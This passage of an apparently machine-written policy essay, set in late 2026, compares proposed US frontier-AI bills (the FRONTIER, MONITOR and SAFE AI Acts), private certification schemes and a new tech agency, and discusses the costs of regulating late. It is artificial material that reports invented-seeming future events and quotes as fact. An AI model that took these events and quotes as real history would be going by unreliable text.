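Nobody seems to have measured how the delay affected companies' confidence, but it probably both raised and lowered it. Executives who had asked for more time could see that the Commission had listened. But companies that believed the July statement and prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that ignored the deadline lost nothing. If this happens again, more companies will wait. That would be a kind of distrust, but one caused by officials changing their minds and missing their own deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models, where the Commission had a finished code, stayed on schedule.

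### Three federal bills

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track two safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

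| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Before a release | No binding federal safety standards to meet | The company needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
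| Special feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Can limit how fast a company's models improve |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as part of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to IAPP, the draft provided for twice-yearly audits and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore have cost $30 million, far more than under the state laws. The draft also covered incidents that caused no actual harm, which would have closed the gap in SB 53, but it left out the state laws' provision on deceptive models.

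Critics of the draft federal bill objected to its effect on the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and narrowed the part that overrode state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill they introduced on 23 July had three sponsors from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It still took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Trahan's latest version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not signed on. Each change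 that satisfied critics on one side risked losing supporters on the other, and the dispute had little to do with how AI works.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious on technical expertise because its evaluators would see models before the company used them, even internally. That would cover the kind of testing in which several of the 2026 break-ins happened. It would also demand the most from the government. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote of OpenAI's own plan for compulsory testing that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would need that industry.

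The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say it would adapt as the technology changes. The clearest example is its treatment of automated research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The bill would let CAISI require a developer to set limits on how quickly its models' abilities grow, or on the resources that go into them, and then keep to those limits. Officials could adjust this requirement without a new law, whereas only Congress could change a number written into the statute. But companies could not know in advance what CAISI would ask for.

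A right of appeal matters most in the bills that let officials hold back a product. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". After the June order that took two Anthropic models offline, companies will want to know what due process would involve, especially how many days an appeal would take, because a right to appeal would be of little use if the next model came out before the ruling.

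In early December, the latest texts were still too new for companies to have much of a record on them, but the developers' own proposals show what they might accept. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to legislators, and it leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim wants strong regulation, and Anthropic may have been aiming for a bill that could pass a Republican Congress. But Anthropic's chief executive had called in June for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, so the draft is a reason to judge companies by the text they propose rather than by their general statements.

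On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force later told frontier developers to hire their auditors by 31 December. A year earlier, California had dropped audits from SB 53. The companies agreed to audits after the break-ins had alarmed the public, when they faced a choice between an accord they had helped to write and laws they had not. They might also find it easier to leave an accord than to get a law repealed. Better drafting of audit rules does not explain their agreement.

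### Private certifiers or a new agency

If legislatures are too slow to keep technical rules up to date, they could leave the details to somebody else. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would leave them to private organisations:

1. The government authorises several private bodies and supervises them.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one, and which.
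3. The body checks that the developer takes more care than the law would otherwise demand.
4. In return, people cannot sue the developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball argues that legal thresholds based on individual models go out of date because developers change their models almost weekly, and that rules should apply to the company instead. SB 53's revenue test partly does this. Competing bodies could also try different methods, so one body's error would not bind the whole industry the way an error in a statute does.

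Developers could choose the most lenient body. Ball proposes safeguards against this, but the supervising officials would still need to know enough to recognise a poor certifier, so the problem of expertise would remain. The legal protection also gives developers one less reason to prevent misuse, because they would no longer fear lawsuits over it. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, and Fathom's chief executive later praised the FRONTIER Act for relying on it, according to another release on Capitol Releases.

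States have begun to try parts of this idea. In September 2026 California passed laws to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire auditors.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA works well even with that backing. An AI version without a law or an agency behind it would be weaker.

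Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology, with powers over safety testing, competition and data. They compare today's improvised measures, such as the June export order, to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. A permanent agency could build up knowledge that a legislature loses whenever its members and staff leave.

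An AI agency could still make technical errors. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had to start at once, so it turned voluntary guidelines into law uncritically. An AI agency under the same pressure might do this with the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves. It would also have to compete with those companies for the few people who understand frontier models, and its remit would be so wide that almost every large technology company would have a reason to oppose it.

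### The cost of waiting for better knowledge

Waiting to regulate until officials understand the technology has risks too, though the argument about naive rules seems to favour it. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report that describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave it too late for any measure to work.

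Their main historical example is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about its weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and infected 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they became much more expensive to fix as the network grew.

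The example supports early action on security, but officials in the 1970s might not have written good rules for a network whose commercial future few people foresaw. Early rules can also become entrenched. The weak encryption that American export limits produced was still putting websites at risk fifteen years after the limits ended. Whatever people build into their systems early persists, whether or not a government required it.

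California's own delay gives a more modest estimate of the harm from waiting. Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto left the state without such a law for a year. During that year, as Bommasani and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Developers took precautions, but no California law required them to write a safety plan or report an incident. No disaster followed, but the state lost a year of reports from which it might have learned earlier which incidents its definitions missed.

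That loss suggests treating different kinds of rules differently. A reporting duty gives officials knowledge they lack, and if they define it badly, they can correct it with little harm to anyone. Wrongly blocking a model harms its developer far more, so the case for expertise and a quick appeal is strongest there. But if a government waits until it has the expertise and an appeal process, its only lawful option in an emergency may be a badly suited one, such as an export control.

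The SAFE AI Act tries to deal with this by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately and delaying most other measures for 18 months. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028.
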